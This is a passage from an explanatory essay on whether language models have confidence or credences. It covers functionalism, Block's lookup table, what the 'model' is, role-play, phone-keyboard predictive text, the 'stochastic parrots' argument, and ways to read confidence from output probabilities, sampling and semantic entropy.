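Keeling and Street point out that language models can have credences of the human kind only if credences are multiply realisable. They say the simplest way to get this result is to accept that credences are functional states and that these states are computational. One can accept this for credences alone. Putnam's original theory covered all mental states, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor later applied the computational part only to states such as belief and desire.

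Functionalism also needs further premises to support the claim that a chatbot is confident. The octopus example shows at most that two kinds of living tissue can produce the same mental state, not that chips can. Putnam gave up the theory in the 1980s. Even if functionalism is true, it implies only that a machine with a state that plays the right role would have a credence, not that any language model has such a state.

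Searle's account is also incomplete. He held that brains have causal powers that computers lack, but he never said which powers produce belief, so we can't check whether a data centre has them. Neither side can settle by reasoning alone whether a particular chatbot can be confident, so the forum commenter was wrong to claim to have done so.

### Same answers, different insides

The commenter was close to an important point, though. Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) describes a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour, with all of the machine's replies written in advance by its programmers. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block thought this machine had the intelligence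 of a toaster, even though it would talk as well as a person for an hour.

We can imagine a machine of this kind for a language model. It contains a table with a row for every possible text up to a certain length, and each row lists the model's exact probabilities for the next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, texts of 20 tokens would need 10^100 rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could build this machine, but it would compute the same function as the model on those texts.

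When asked "Who directed *Fight Club*?", both systems assign the same probability to "David", and both would produce "I'm not sure" equally often if we asked about an obscure film. But the table gets its numbers by finding a row. It doesn't estimate whether "David Fincher" is right, and the row for a slightly different wording of the question has no connection to this one. The network might calculate something like an estimate of how reliable its answer is, and use that calculation for many questions. We can't tell from the outputs whether it does, because the table's outputs are identical.

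So the function a system computes doesn't settle whether it is confident in the mentalist sense. Objectors are right that a system could give good answers, and even express doubt appropriately, without having the relevant inner state. But the example counts just as much against their objection. If two systems can compute the same function while only one has that state, then the fact that a system computes a function is no reason to deny that it has the state.

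Behaviourists can reply to Block's example by saying that the table would have credences if its choices followed the right pattern. Many people find this hard to accept, but anyone who accepts it has even less reason to worry about whether a chatbot is a function.

Even the largest real network can't be Block's table, because it has no room for a separate row for every text. It has to use the same parameters for many different questions, which means it uses shortcuts, but those shortcuts may not include a general estimate of its own correctness.

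### What exactly would be confident?

"The model is confident" may be a statement about several different things, and people often slide from one to another without noticing.

One candidate is the weights, the model's trained parameters, which sit in a file that is the same whether or not anyone is using it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, reports that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the weights as the thing we talk to, because they are only numbers and can't compute anything until hardware uses them. Keeling and Street presume that if language models have credences, the weights encode them. Both could be right. Someone asleep still believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the weights might similarly store a standing credence. But they can't contain confidence in a particular answer before that answer exists.

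Experimenters look for a confidence signal in a run, when the network processes a text and computes a new set of activations. Each token takes a separate pass, but an estimate need not be lost between passes. In the usual design, later passes reuse or recompute the same vectors for the earlier text, so an estimate that the network forms while processing the question can still affect the end of the answer.

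A third candidate is the whole system around the model. Shanahan sees no category mistake in saying that such a system has beliefs. We may say that Wikipedia "knew" where Burundi is, but we don't mean it literally, and he thinks the same is true of a bare model. In his view, a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them appropriately in light of evidence from the world. A system that regularly consulted a reliable website and corrected its predictions would have a better claim to beliefs than a bare model, and so would one that formed hypotheses about a picture, verified them and learned from its mistakes. He is cautious even about these systems, because they don't share a world with us the way other people do.

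Shanahan wrote this in 2022 and early 2023, and his example was a simple question-answering program. Chatbots that search the web and test the code they write come closer to meeting his condition, at least within a conversation. His condition also seems too strict for decision confidence. A rat that learned to sort smells and then lost the ability to learn anything more might still wait longer after correct choices, and we would have no reason to say its confidence had disappeared.

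### One conversation, many machines

Companies spread chats over many chips and move them around without the user noticing, so different hardware may answer each question. For this reason, Chalmers also rejects the idea that we talk to a particular piece of hardware. He then considers whether we talk to a "virtual instance", one running copy of a model that may move between machines. But a company can switch models in the middle of a conversation, and this doesn't seem to destroy whatever we were talking to.

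He settles on what he calls a thread. According to the passage Congdon quotes, a thread is a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls a thread virtual in the same sense that a shopping basket on a website is virtual. Many computers around the world may store and update the basket, but it is a real thing that you can put a book into. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* uses Chalmers's example to argue against the philosopher Jonathan Birch.

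Birch thinks chatbots create the illusion that someone is present throughout the conversation. One reply may be computed in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. He compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment. Reading a full transcript of the last visit helps each doctor give better care, but the patient is still seeing a different doctor. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that the comparison is unfair because two doctors have different brains and different pasts, whereas each machine can have the same weights and the same text. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, also argue against Birch's view that the characters in these conversations are only projections in the user's mind.

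Most of this dispute is about whether anyone persists, but confidence doesn't have to last long. A man with severe amnesia can be sure of his answer while he is giving it. So even if Birch is right that nobody accompanies the user from one message to the next, a single run of the model could still contain an estimate of whether its answer is right.

Persistence does matter when we ask a follow-up question. Congdon notes that some versions of GPT-5 automatically send different messages to different internal models. Suppose one model answers a question about a film and another receives the message "How sure were you?" The second model may produce a sensible percentage, but it isn't a report of any state of the first model. You can avoid confusing the two by recording which model produced the answer and which produced the estimate, or by asking for both in one reply.

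Chalmers claims only that threads have *quasi-beliefs*. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. The term lets people discuss what a chatbot will do without first agreeing on whether it has a mind. The definition is very easy to meet, as Chalmers admits, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Many chatbots would have "quasi-confidence" in the same sense. But Block's table would have it too, so it can't be the mentalist credence that most researchers mean.

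### Characters and role-play

The remaining candidate is the speaker the text presents. A chatbot's replies read as the words of a helpful assistant with a name, and when they include "I'm certain", the "I" seems to refer to this assistant.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare the program to an improvising actor. Hidden text at the start of a conversation describes a character, such as a knowledgeable assistant, and the model continues the dialogue in character. They call the model, together with the procedure that picks its words, a simulator. It can produce any number of characters, but they hold that it has no beliefs or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". They mainly discuss models before post-training.

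Shanahan and his co-authors illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. When the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. But if the person has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never chosen one. Shanahan and his co-authors think the program likewise keeps open a range of characters who would fit the conversation so far. They add that a chatbot could commit to an object by writing it in a hidden monologue, as models that reason before they reply can do.

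The role-play account also covers false statements that sound confident. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup might say that France, the 2018 winners, are the champions. A person who said this would believe it, but on this account the model is playing the part of a knowledgeable person from 2018. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, develops a related view in which talking to a chatbot is a kind of make-believe.

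If this is right, a chatbot's "I'm certain" describes the character it is playing, and we would need more evidence to attribute the certainty to the program. But role-play can't fully explain a correct answer. An improviser playing a quiz champion can fake the champion's manner, but she can't name the capital of Burkina Faso unless something in her picks out "Ouagadougou". Shanahan and colleagues explain that the model answers "Paris" to a question about France because its training text often states this fact in contexts where accuracy matters. That explains how the model came to produce the answer, but not whether it also has an estimate of how reliable the answer is, or whether that estimate affects what the character says.

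### Is the model a library?

Another argument against the model having any confidence is that it only passes on other people's. A library isn't confident of anything, even though it contains many books by confident writers. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which transmit what people have written without having ideas of their own. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend this view and then raise a problem for it.

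Defenders have to explain how a library could produce new sentences. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a broken photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, even though nobody meant to make it, because its meaning comes from the author of the original. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a new sentence from a language model can get its meaning in a similar way, because the words come from human writing and the model arranges them in a way that is sensitive to what makes human writing intelligible. A program that drew words at random would lack this sensitivity. Even if it produced "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by luck, they think the result would be no more a sentence than a pattern made by wind in the sand.

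The problem comes from new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to invent a name for a historical figure and give true facts about that person. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so it can't have inherited its reference from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the reference comes from the people who rated the model's answers, its makers, the user or the reader. They find difficulties with each, but think the last is the most promising.

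Lederman and Mahowald say it would be simpler to suppose that the model *intended* the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it is rational and has them. For anyone who thinks this theory might be true, such cases are some evidence that language models have beliefs. The evidence is limited because Lederman and Mahowald assume for the sake of argument that models can do these tasks reliably. An interpretationist would also have to accept that Block's table has beliefs if it behaved the same way. Readers who can't accept that need to know what happens inside the model to judge whether it has beliefs.

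The example of new names suggests a similar test for confidence. If a chatbot writes "I'm certain that vaccines cause autism", the certainty could come entirely from people who wrote such things online. But suppose it answers a new question and gives its answer a 60% chance of being right. Nobody in the training text was discussing that answer, so if such estimates are accurate over many questions, the model isn't just copying somebody's opinion of the answer. A defender of the library view can reply that people tend to hedge when they write about obscure subjects, and that the model has learned to do the same. To rule this out, we would need questions on which the model's reliability differs from what people's hedging would suggest.

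### Whose confidence is the flat-earther's?

Suppose we give a bare model the text "I've studied this for twenty years and I've never been so sure of anything. Whatever NASA tells you, the Earth is", and it gives "flat" a probability of 0.9. We then give it "From a school geography textbook: The Earth is", and the probability of "flat" falls to 0.001. These numbers are invented, but a good predictor of text should behave roughly like this. Is the model confident that the Earth is flat?

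The weights are the same in both cases. If they encode one credence about the shape of the Earth, it can't be both 0.9 and 0.001, so at least one of these numbers must measure something else. Presumably both measure how likely the word is to come next, given who seems to be writing. A geographer predicting the next word of the first sentence could be 90% sure it is "flat" while having no doubt that the Earth is round.

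The flat-earther in the text is certain that the Earth is flat only in the sense that Othello is certain that Desdemona has betrayed him. Othello's certainty is part of the play, and we can't infer from it what Shakespeare believed. *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness*, a blog post, makes a similar distinction. If a model writes a story about Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, we can still ask whether the model is conscious, even though nobody thinks that the characters are.

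If the conversation goes on in the same voice, Chalmers could say that the thread now quasi-believes in a flat Earth. Congdon objects that if an instruction to play a villain can instantly reverse a system's "beliefs", they are predictions that depend on context, not psychological states. His objection is a good reason not to treat the character's opinions as the program's. But an actress also says different things when the director gives her a new part, while her own beliefs stay the same. A reversal in the text therefore shows that the character has changed, but not whether anything in the program stayed the same.

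To find out, we could ask the model to drop the character and plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago, then check whether it uses the distances of a round Earth. But even if the route were correct, the model might just have changed characters again. Researchers would have better evidence if they found that something inside the model marked "the Earth is flat" as false *while* the model was writing "flat".

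Unlike the flat-earther, the assistant is the character that post-training makes the default speaker, and post-training often rewards correct answers. So if the model has an estimate of whether an answer is right, training favors using that estimate when the model writes as the assistant. When that happens, the distinction between the model's confidence and the assistant's matters little. It matters much more for the flat-earther, because "the character is confident that the Earth is flat" is true and "the model is confident that the Earth is flat" is probably false.

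## Test the comparison with a phone keyboard

The forum commenter compared the Carnegie Mellon study to proving that a phone's predictive text has confidence in its suggestions, and expected readers to find the idea of a confident keyboard absurd. The comparison works only if keyboards have no confidence and chatbots share whatever feature explains why. We can check both points because Google and Apple have published accounts of how their keyboards work.

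### How a keyboard chooses its suggestions

The simplest method is to count pairs of words. Suppose a programmer collects a large number of text messages and counts which words come after "see" and "you":

| Word just typed | Next word | Times counted | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| see | you | 60 | 0.60 |
| see | it | 25 | 0.25 |
| see | the | 15 | 0.15 |
| you | are | 80 | 0.40 |
| you | too | 60 | 0.30 |
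| you | soon | 40 | 0.20 |
| you | there | 20 | 0.10 |

After "see", a keyboard that uses this table suggests "you", "it" and "the". But after "see you", it uses only the last word and suggests "are" first. Counting longer sequences improves the suggestions. If "soon" came next in 36 of the 60 cases of "see you", its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.60 and it becomes the first suggestion.

Engineers call a sequence of n words an n-gram. The main English model in Google's keyboard, Gboard, used sequences of up to five words, according to *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018). Most possible sequences are too rare to be worth storing. The model's 164,000 words could form about 27 billion pairs, but it stored only 1.25 million n-grams of all lengths. It therefore searched for the longest stored sequence that matched what the user had typed, and also checked shorter ones.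 Engineers usually smooth the counts too, as *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019) explains. Smoothing typically moves a little probability from sequences that occurred in the collection to ones that didn't, so that a new phrase doesn't get a probability of zero.

A keyboard like this is a small, incomplete version of Block's table. It has separate entries for "see you" and "meet you", and nothing connects them.

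Google then trained a small neural network to do the same job. It had to run on cheap phones without draining the battery and respond within the 20 milliseconds users expect, so Google limited it to 10,000 words and 1.4 million parameters. The network reads a message one word at a time, updating a list of numbers after each word, so it can use more than the last four words. Like a chatbot's network, it turns words into vectors and logits into probabilities, and its training uses the same kind of loss. On a sample of logged typing, its top suggestion matched the user's next word 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for the n-gram model.

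Apple also moved to neural networks. *Can Global Semantic Context Improve Neural Language Models?* describes Apple's attempt to improve the network behind its QuickType keyboard by giving it information about a whole document instead of a few neighbouring words. In 2023, Apple announced in *iOS 17 makes iPhone more personal and intuitive* that autocorrect would use a transformer language model to predict words. Most chatbots also run on transformers, so some phone keyboards now use small models of the same kind as the chatbots people compare with them.

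### When a keyboard has "low confidence"

In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people use their phones to write captions for photographs. Each person used three versions of a keyboard. One always showed three suggested words, one never showed any, and one hid them when the system had "low confidence".

The keyboard's network gave a probability to each of its three suggestions. The researchers defined confidence as low when the highest of these was below a threshold, and the suggestion bar then went blank. To choose this rule, they ran the network at 1,000 places in existing captions and recorded whether the actual next word was among the three suggestions. They compared the highest, average and lowest of the three probabilities, and the highest best separated hits from misses.

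They set the threshold so that suggestions would appear half of the time. The false positive rate was then 25.7%, so the keyboard would still have shown suggestions about a quarter of the time when all three were wrong. Since the overall rate was half, it must have shown them more than half of the time when one was right.

Here, "low confidence" means a very limited form of decision confidence. The highest probability tracks whether the keyboard's own suggestions are right, and it changes what the keyboard does. We credited rats with decision confidence on the same two grounds. The evidence from the rats is stronger because their waiting time tracked success even when the smells were the same, whereas the network always gives the same probabilities for the same words. The researchers also wrote the rule that hides the suggestions, so the keyboard as a whole, not the network, acts on the highest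 probability.

The keyboard estimates what the person typing will write next. If a user is writing "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the right suggestion is "Sydney". A probability of 0.9 for "Sydney" would be a good estimate of this user's next word, not a credence about Australia.

Google's engineers use the word in the same way. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write that Gboard can offer longer suggestions in the middle of a line "when the confidence is high". They are using "confidence" as shorthand for a number that helps predict which suggestions are right. They would presumably withdraw the statement if the number stopped doing that, but not if someone proved that keyboards have no minds. Still, engineers make and test the kind of statement that the commenter treated as absurd, and they build products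 on it.

### What the two programs share and where they differ

A phone keyboard's network and a chatbot's network both output a probability for each possible next piece of text, but they differ in at least four ways.

| | Phone keyboard | Chatbot | Does the difference bear on confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters in Gboard's 2023 models | 405 billion in Llama 3.1 405B | Only indirectly; mostly on skill |
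| Inner computation | Stored counts or a small network | A very large network with many layers | Yes |
| Later training | More prediction, on what users type | Examples, ratings and rewards | Yes |
| Use of its own earlier text | Only if the user accepts its suggestions | Always | Yes |

Size mostly affects a network's skill. A network with 60,000 times as many parameters can store far more facts and recognise far more patterns. It also has more room for an estimate of its own reliability, but it may not have one. A small size doesn't rule out every kind of confidence, since Arnold and his colleagues' rule needed only one number.

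The inner computation matters because mentalist credence and decision confidence are both states inside a system. A count-based keyboard contains only records of how often words follow one another, and none of these represents whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. A neural network computes many numbers between its input and its output, and some of them might represent whether a statement is true. We can't tell whether they do from the type of network alone, because Apple's keyboard also uses a transformer.

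Later training can change what counts as a right answer. Xu and colleagues first trained Gboard's models on public web pages and then on what people typed on their phones, so the target remained the next word, true or not. A chatbot's target changes, because post-training favours the responses that raters prefer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) lists helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty among the raters' criteria. If the raters reward true answers, an estimate of whether an answer will succeed becomes partly an estimate of whether it is true. But they may also reward a firm tone, and then the chatbot will learn to sound sure whether or not it has such an estimate.

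You can easily test the last difference on a phone. If you keep tapping the middle suggestion, the keyboard keeps predicting from its own earlier words, as a chatbot does. So the difference lies more in how people use the two programs than in what the networks can do. It still matters for decision confidence, because a system needs an answer of its own before it can estimate whether that answer is right. A keyboard's user normally chooses the words. A chatbot's answer becomes part of its input, so a later pass can respond to it, for example by continuing "Actually, that's wrong." This correction might come from an estimate that the answer was wrong, or it might only be a phrase that often appears at that point in a text.

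### "It only predicts the next token"

The comparison with autocomplete often rests on a more general argument. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They argued that a language model strings together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". In a passage that *Deflating Deflationism* quotes, they say the resulting text isn't grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. Their reason is that training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. In their view, readers find the text meaningful because they are used to interpreting other people's words.

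Bender and Alexander Koller had made a related point in 2020 with a story about a clever octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages in English through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other person and they ask how to fight it off with sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

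Chatbots now give sensible answers to questions like this one, which counts against the story. Its defenders can reply that the training text contains a lot of advice about bears, so a sensible answer doesn't show that the model knows what a bear is.

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and argue that fluent text leads us to imagine a mind behind it. If they are right, when a chatbot writes "I'm certain that Canberra is the capital", we can conclude only that this was a likely sequence of words.

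A chatbot's network does predict the next token, but the argument depends on the word "only", which can mean two things. It can mean that the network outputs only probabilities for the next token, which is true. It can also mean that the network computes nothing else of interest while producing those probabilities, which doesn't follow from the first claim.

Millière and Buckner call this type of mistake the "Redescription Fallacy". Describing a piano as hammers that strike strings doesn't show that it can't produce harmony, just as describing a brain as firing neurons doesn't show that it can't think. To show that a system lacks some ability, a critic needs evidence that a system of that description couldn't have it. We have such evidence for the count-based keyboard, because we know everything it stores. The phrase "next-token prediction" isn't such evidence for a chatbot, because it describes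 the network's task and not how the network performs it.

An experiment with the board game Othello illustrates the difference. In 2022 Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The network's activations encoded which squares held which pieces. When the researchers altered this encoded board, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board. So a system trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can represent the situation the sequence describes, and use that representation. Othello is much simpler than the world, though, so the experiment doesn't show that chatbots have an accurate model of geography.

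*Deflating Deflationism* distinguishes two ways of using facts about training or mechanism to argue against a mental state. One is to argue that we don't need the mental state to explain what the model does. This works only if the explanation without the mental state competes with the mental one and is better.

A mechanical explanation and a psychological one are often compatible. We can explain why a woman picked up her umbrella by describing her neurons or by saying she thought it would rain, and most people accept both explanations. Similarly, predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, so the fact that a network learned to predict text isn't evidence that it didn't learn to add.

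Explaining a chatbot's output as prediction assumes less, but that doesn't always make it the better explanation, because it fits every possible output. The chatbot was predicting the next token whether it wrote "Canberra" or "Sydney". If we say instead that it estimates its own reliability and uses that estimate, we expect it to decline to answer more often when it would have got the question wrong. That expectation could turn out to be false, so this explanation tells us more. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, similarly accepts that engineers build and train these models around next-token prediction, but argues that the word "just" understates what they are.

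*Deflating Deflationism* concedes that the argument has force against claims about consciousness. A model's training text includes many people's descriptions of their experiences, so we can explain why the model writes such descriptions without supposing that it has experiences. The same goes for a chatbot that writes "I feel certain".

The other argument is that the model's history rules the mental state out. Bender and her colleagues argue this way when they say that the model never shared thoughts with a listener. *Deflating Deflationism* replies that a model could learn to represent people's intentions while learning to predict what they write, or while training on their preferences. The paper presents this as plausible, not established, so the reply shows at most that Bender and her colleagues haven't proved their claim.

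The claim about communication also matters less for confidence than for meaning, because a rat can have decision confidence without trying to communicate. The claim that language models have no model of the world is more relevant, because a system can hardly have a credence about Burundi if nothing in it represents Burundi. But describing a network's task or comparing it to a parrot can't establish that claim, because the claim is about what is inside the network.

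### McCarthy's thermostat

Someone who accepts that a keyboard has a thin kind of confidence may worry about what else they would have to accept. In 1979 John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued in "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" that we can say even a thermostat has beliefs. Its three possible beliefs are that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right.

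McCarthy chose the thermostat because a simple case makes clear what attributing a belief involves, though he didn't think engineers needed this language to understand thermostats. He compared it to counting 0 and 1 as numbers, even though nobody would need a number system just for empty sets and sets with one member. In his view, it is legitimate to attribute a belief to a machine when the attribution gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us predict, repair or improve the machine, and most useful when we know little about the machine's structure. By this standard, we have more reason to talk about a chatbot's beliefs than a thermostat's.

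Searle replied to McCarthy in 1980 that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that gives beliefs to both must be wrong. A related objection is that saying "the thermostat believes that the room is too cold" tells us nothing new if it means only that a metal strip has bent far enough to close a switch.

*Deflating Deflationism* faces the same charge because it defends attributing beliefs to language models in an undemanding sense, where a belief is roughly an inner state that represents something and plays the causal role we expect of a belief. A critic can say that this definition is so weak that it is trivial that some machines have beliefs. The paper replies that the definition isn't arbitrary, because it picks out a real but simple kind of mental state, even if human beliefs involve more. This answers the critic only if the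 definition excludes some systems we might otherwise have included.

Some systems don't have decision confidence. An ordinary thermostat doesn't, because it switches the boiler on at the same reading whether its sensor is working or broken. Suppose an engineer adds a second sensor and makes the thermostat wait whenever the two readings are far apart. The improved thermostat has a state that tracks whether its reading is likely to be right and that affects what it does. It therefore has some decision confidence while the ordinary one has none, and we could discover this difference by breaking a sensor.

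Calling a phone keyboard confident is meaningful, but the standard is low. If calling a chatbot confident means no more than that, it may well be true, but few people would care. People who ask whether a chatbot is confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia want to know whether it has an estimate about Australia and whether the model itself uses that estimate.

### Intelligence is a separate question

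Decision confidence requires little intelligence, since rats have it. "It's just autocomplete" is often a claim that a language model isn't intelligent, and people wrongly infer from this that it can't be confident.

Intelligence is also hard to establish from good answers. Millière and Buckner suggest first assuming that a model only retrieves memorised text, then checking whether the evidence refutes this. The assumption is reasonable because neural networks can memorise millions of labels that researchers have assigned at random. A student who finds the answer key before an exam may get full marks without understanding anything, and a model may do the same if the exam was in its training text.

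Critics also point to failures on slightly altered questions. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of his injured son, "That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the mother. *Deflating Deflationism* reports that language models still gave this answer when the riddle said the mother had died, and compares this to a mistake that people make. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the question should say Noah. We don't conclude from this that people can't reason, and we shouldn't conclude that they have no sense of how sure they are, although that sense evidently didn't prevent the mistake.

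By late 2026 there was good evidence that language models could do some intellectual work well. Millière and Buckner report that models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, placed between the 80th and 99th percentiles on graduate admissions tests like the GRE and the LSAT, and could write essays that were often better than the average undergraduate's. Models released since then are far more capable.

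Skill like this doesn't tell us whether a model represents its own uncertainty. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person but has no estimate of whether its answer is right. Or suppose two students each get 70 out of 100 questions right, and each is asked to mark 30 answers they doubt. Of the answers Anna marks, 25 are wrong. Ben marks his at random, so only about 9 of the answers he marks are wrong. They have the same score, but only Anna can tell which of her answers are likely to be wrong.

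Confidence and accuracy also separate in real systems. The drug that Lak and his colleagues gave rats disrupted the animals' confidence but not their accuracy. The caption keyboard's network, by contrast, was right on its first guess only 46% of the time, yet its probabilities helped to distinguish good suggestions from bad ones.

High scores can make confidence harder to study. If a model gets 99 out of 100 problems right, researchers can't tell from its one mistake whether it is less confident when it is wrong. They need questions that the model often gets wrong.

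Skill can still be indirect evidence of confidence. Someone working on a long proof has to decide which steps to trust and which approaches to abandon, and a model that does this well might be relying on an estimate of its own correctness. But it might also succeed by producing many attempts and having another program check them. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing some measure of the model's confidence with its right and wrong answers, question by question.

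## Read confidence off the output probabilities

The most direct measure to try is the probability that a model gives to each possible next token, such as "Yes". But a credence is in a proposition, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, which people can assert in countless different sequences of tokens. We therefore need a rule for converting token probabilities into credences.

### Three exact rules and a rough one

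Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle, and they examine three. Suppose a researcher asks a model "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and finds these probabilities for the next token (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 |
| yes | 0.10 |
| sure | 0.05 |
| No | 0.15 |
| no | 0.05 |
| probably | 0.12 |
| anything else | 0.03 |

The simple principle uses only the probability of "Yes":

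credence = P(Yes) = 0.50

The additive principle includes every token that means yes:

credence = P(Yes) + P(yes) + P(sure) = 0.65

The normalised principle divides that sum by the total for all tokens that mean either yes or no:

credence = 0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 0.20) ≈ 0.76

Keeling and Street reject all three. The simple principle favours one way of agreeing for no good reason. If 0.10 of the probability moved from "Yes" to "yes", the model's supposed credence would fall to 0.40, although its view on whether Fincher directed the film would be the same. The additive principle fails because models also give some probability to irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke". In our example, the credence that Fincher directed the film would be 0.65 and the credence that he didn't 0.20, which don't add to 1.

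The normalised principle fixes this by leaving out the irrelevant tokens, but it also leaves out "probably". It counts "Yes" and not "triangle" because "Yes" expresses an attitude to the claim, but "probably" expresses one too. If we include "probably", we have to combine the model's 12% chance of writing the word with the degree of confidence the word expresses. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to do this. They add that the probabilities can change when the researcher rewords the question, so even a rule that handled every token would have to favour one wording.

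These are good objections to an exact rule. Under each principle, the model has a certain credence *if and only if* the output has a certain probability, and few measures of anyone's confidence could meet that standard. A rat's waiting time doesn't give us its exact confidence either. Under a rougher rule, it would be some evidence of a high credence if the tokens for yes got far more probability than the tokens for no.

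How we count "Probably" makes little difference to the rough rule. Counting it as a full yes gives 0.77 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.79, and counting it as a full no gives about 0.67. So if the model has a credence that Fincher directed the film, and the output reflects it at all, that credence is above 0.5.

The rough rule can still go wrong, in ways that a researcher can check for. The tokens for yes and no might have probabilities of only 0.02 and 0.01, while "The" and "Well" get most of the rest. The normalised figure would again be about 0.67, but it would be based on only 3% of the total probability. This is a risk with chatbots, which often open with words like "Certainly" or "Sure". ("Sure" might mean yes, or it might begin "Sure, I can help with that.") The model might also give "Yes" a higher probability whatever the question, so the researcher should also ask about directors who didn't make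 the film.

More fundamentally, the rough rule assumes the model has a credence to measure. A high probability for "Yes" might reflect only how people tend to answer questions like this one.

### Temperature and sampling settings

Users can often change the output probabilities without changing the model. The temperature setting, T, divides every logit in the softmax formula:

probability of a token = e^(its logit ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(logit ÷ T) over all tokens

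For the earlier toy vocabulary, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, this gives (rounded):

| Temperature | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The order of the tokens never changes, but the top probability drops from 0.87 to 0.51. Keeling and Street point out that a credence, if the model has one, should be encoded in its weights, and the weights are identical in all three rows. Raising the temperature therefore lowers the top probability without making the model less sure of who directed the film.

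Sampling settings cause a similar problem when researchers count answers. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, the token with logit 0 could never appear, and at temperature 1 the top token would be chosen 73% of the time instead of 67%. Top-p sampling allows the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds p. With p = 0.5, only the top token would qualify, so the model would give the same answer every time. A researcher who didn't know about the setting might conclude that the model was certain.

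In reply to their own worry, Keeling and Street suggest that the settings used in training aren't arbitrary. Developers typically train models at a temperature of 1, so training adjusts the weights to make the probabilities at that temperature better predictions. Top-p sampling with p = 1 excludes nothing, so answers occur in proportion to the model's probabilities. This seems right. Similarly, the colours in a photograph depend on the filter, but the view without a filter isn't just one choice among many.

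The reply removes a distortion, but it doesn't show that the undistorted numbers are credences. Keeling and Street think we still lack an explanation of why a model's credences would show up in its answers.

### Asking the same question many times

To estimate a model's confidence on an open question like "Who directed *Fight Club*?", which has no "Yes" token to look up, researchers can run the model on it many times, starting afresh each time. If the answer is Fincher in 95 of 100 runs, they might put the model's confidence at about 95%. If the answer is Fincher in 40 runs, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25, they might put it at about 40%.

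When the answer is a single token, this is only a slow way to estimate that token's probability. It becomes useful with longer answers, because different sentences can give the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with the capital of France. One model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Another answers "Paris" with 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The probabilities are the same, but the second model's uncertainty is mostly about wording.

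To tell the two apart, Kuhn and his colleagues use entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

entropy = −(the sum of p × ln p over all the possibilities)

Entropy is zero when one possibility has all the probability, and for a given number of possibilities it is highest when they are equally likely. Both models have an entropy of 0.94 if we treat every wording as a separate possibility. If we first add up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning, the second model has 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, and its entropy falls to 0.33, while the first model's stays at 0.94. Kuhn and colleagues call entropy calculated this way semantic entropy.

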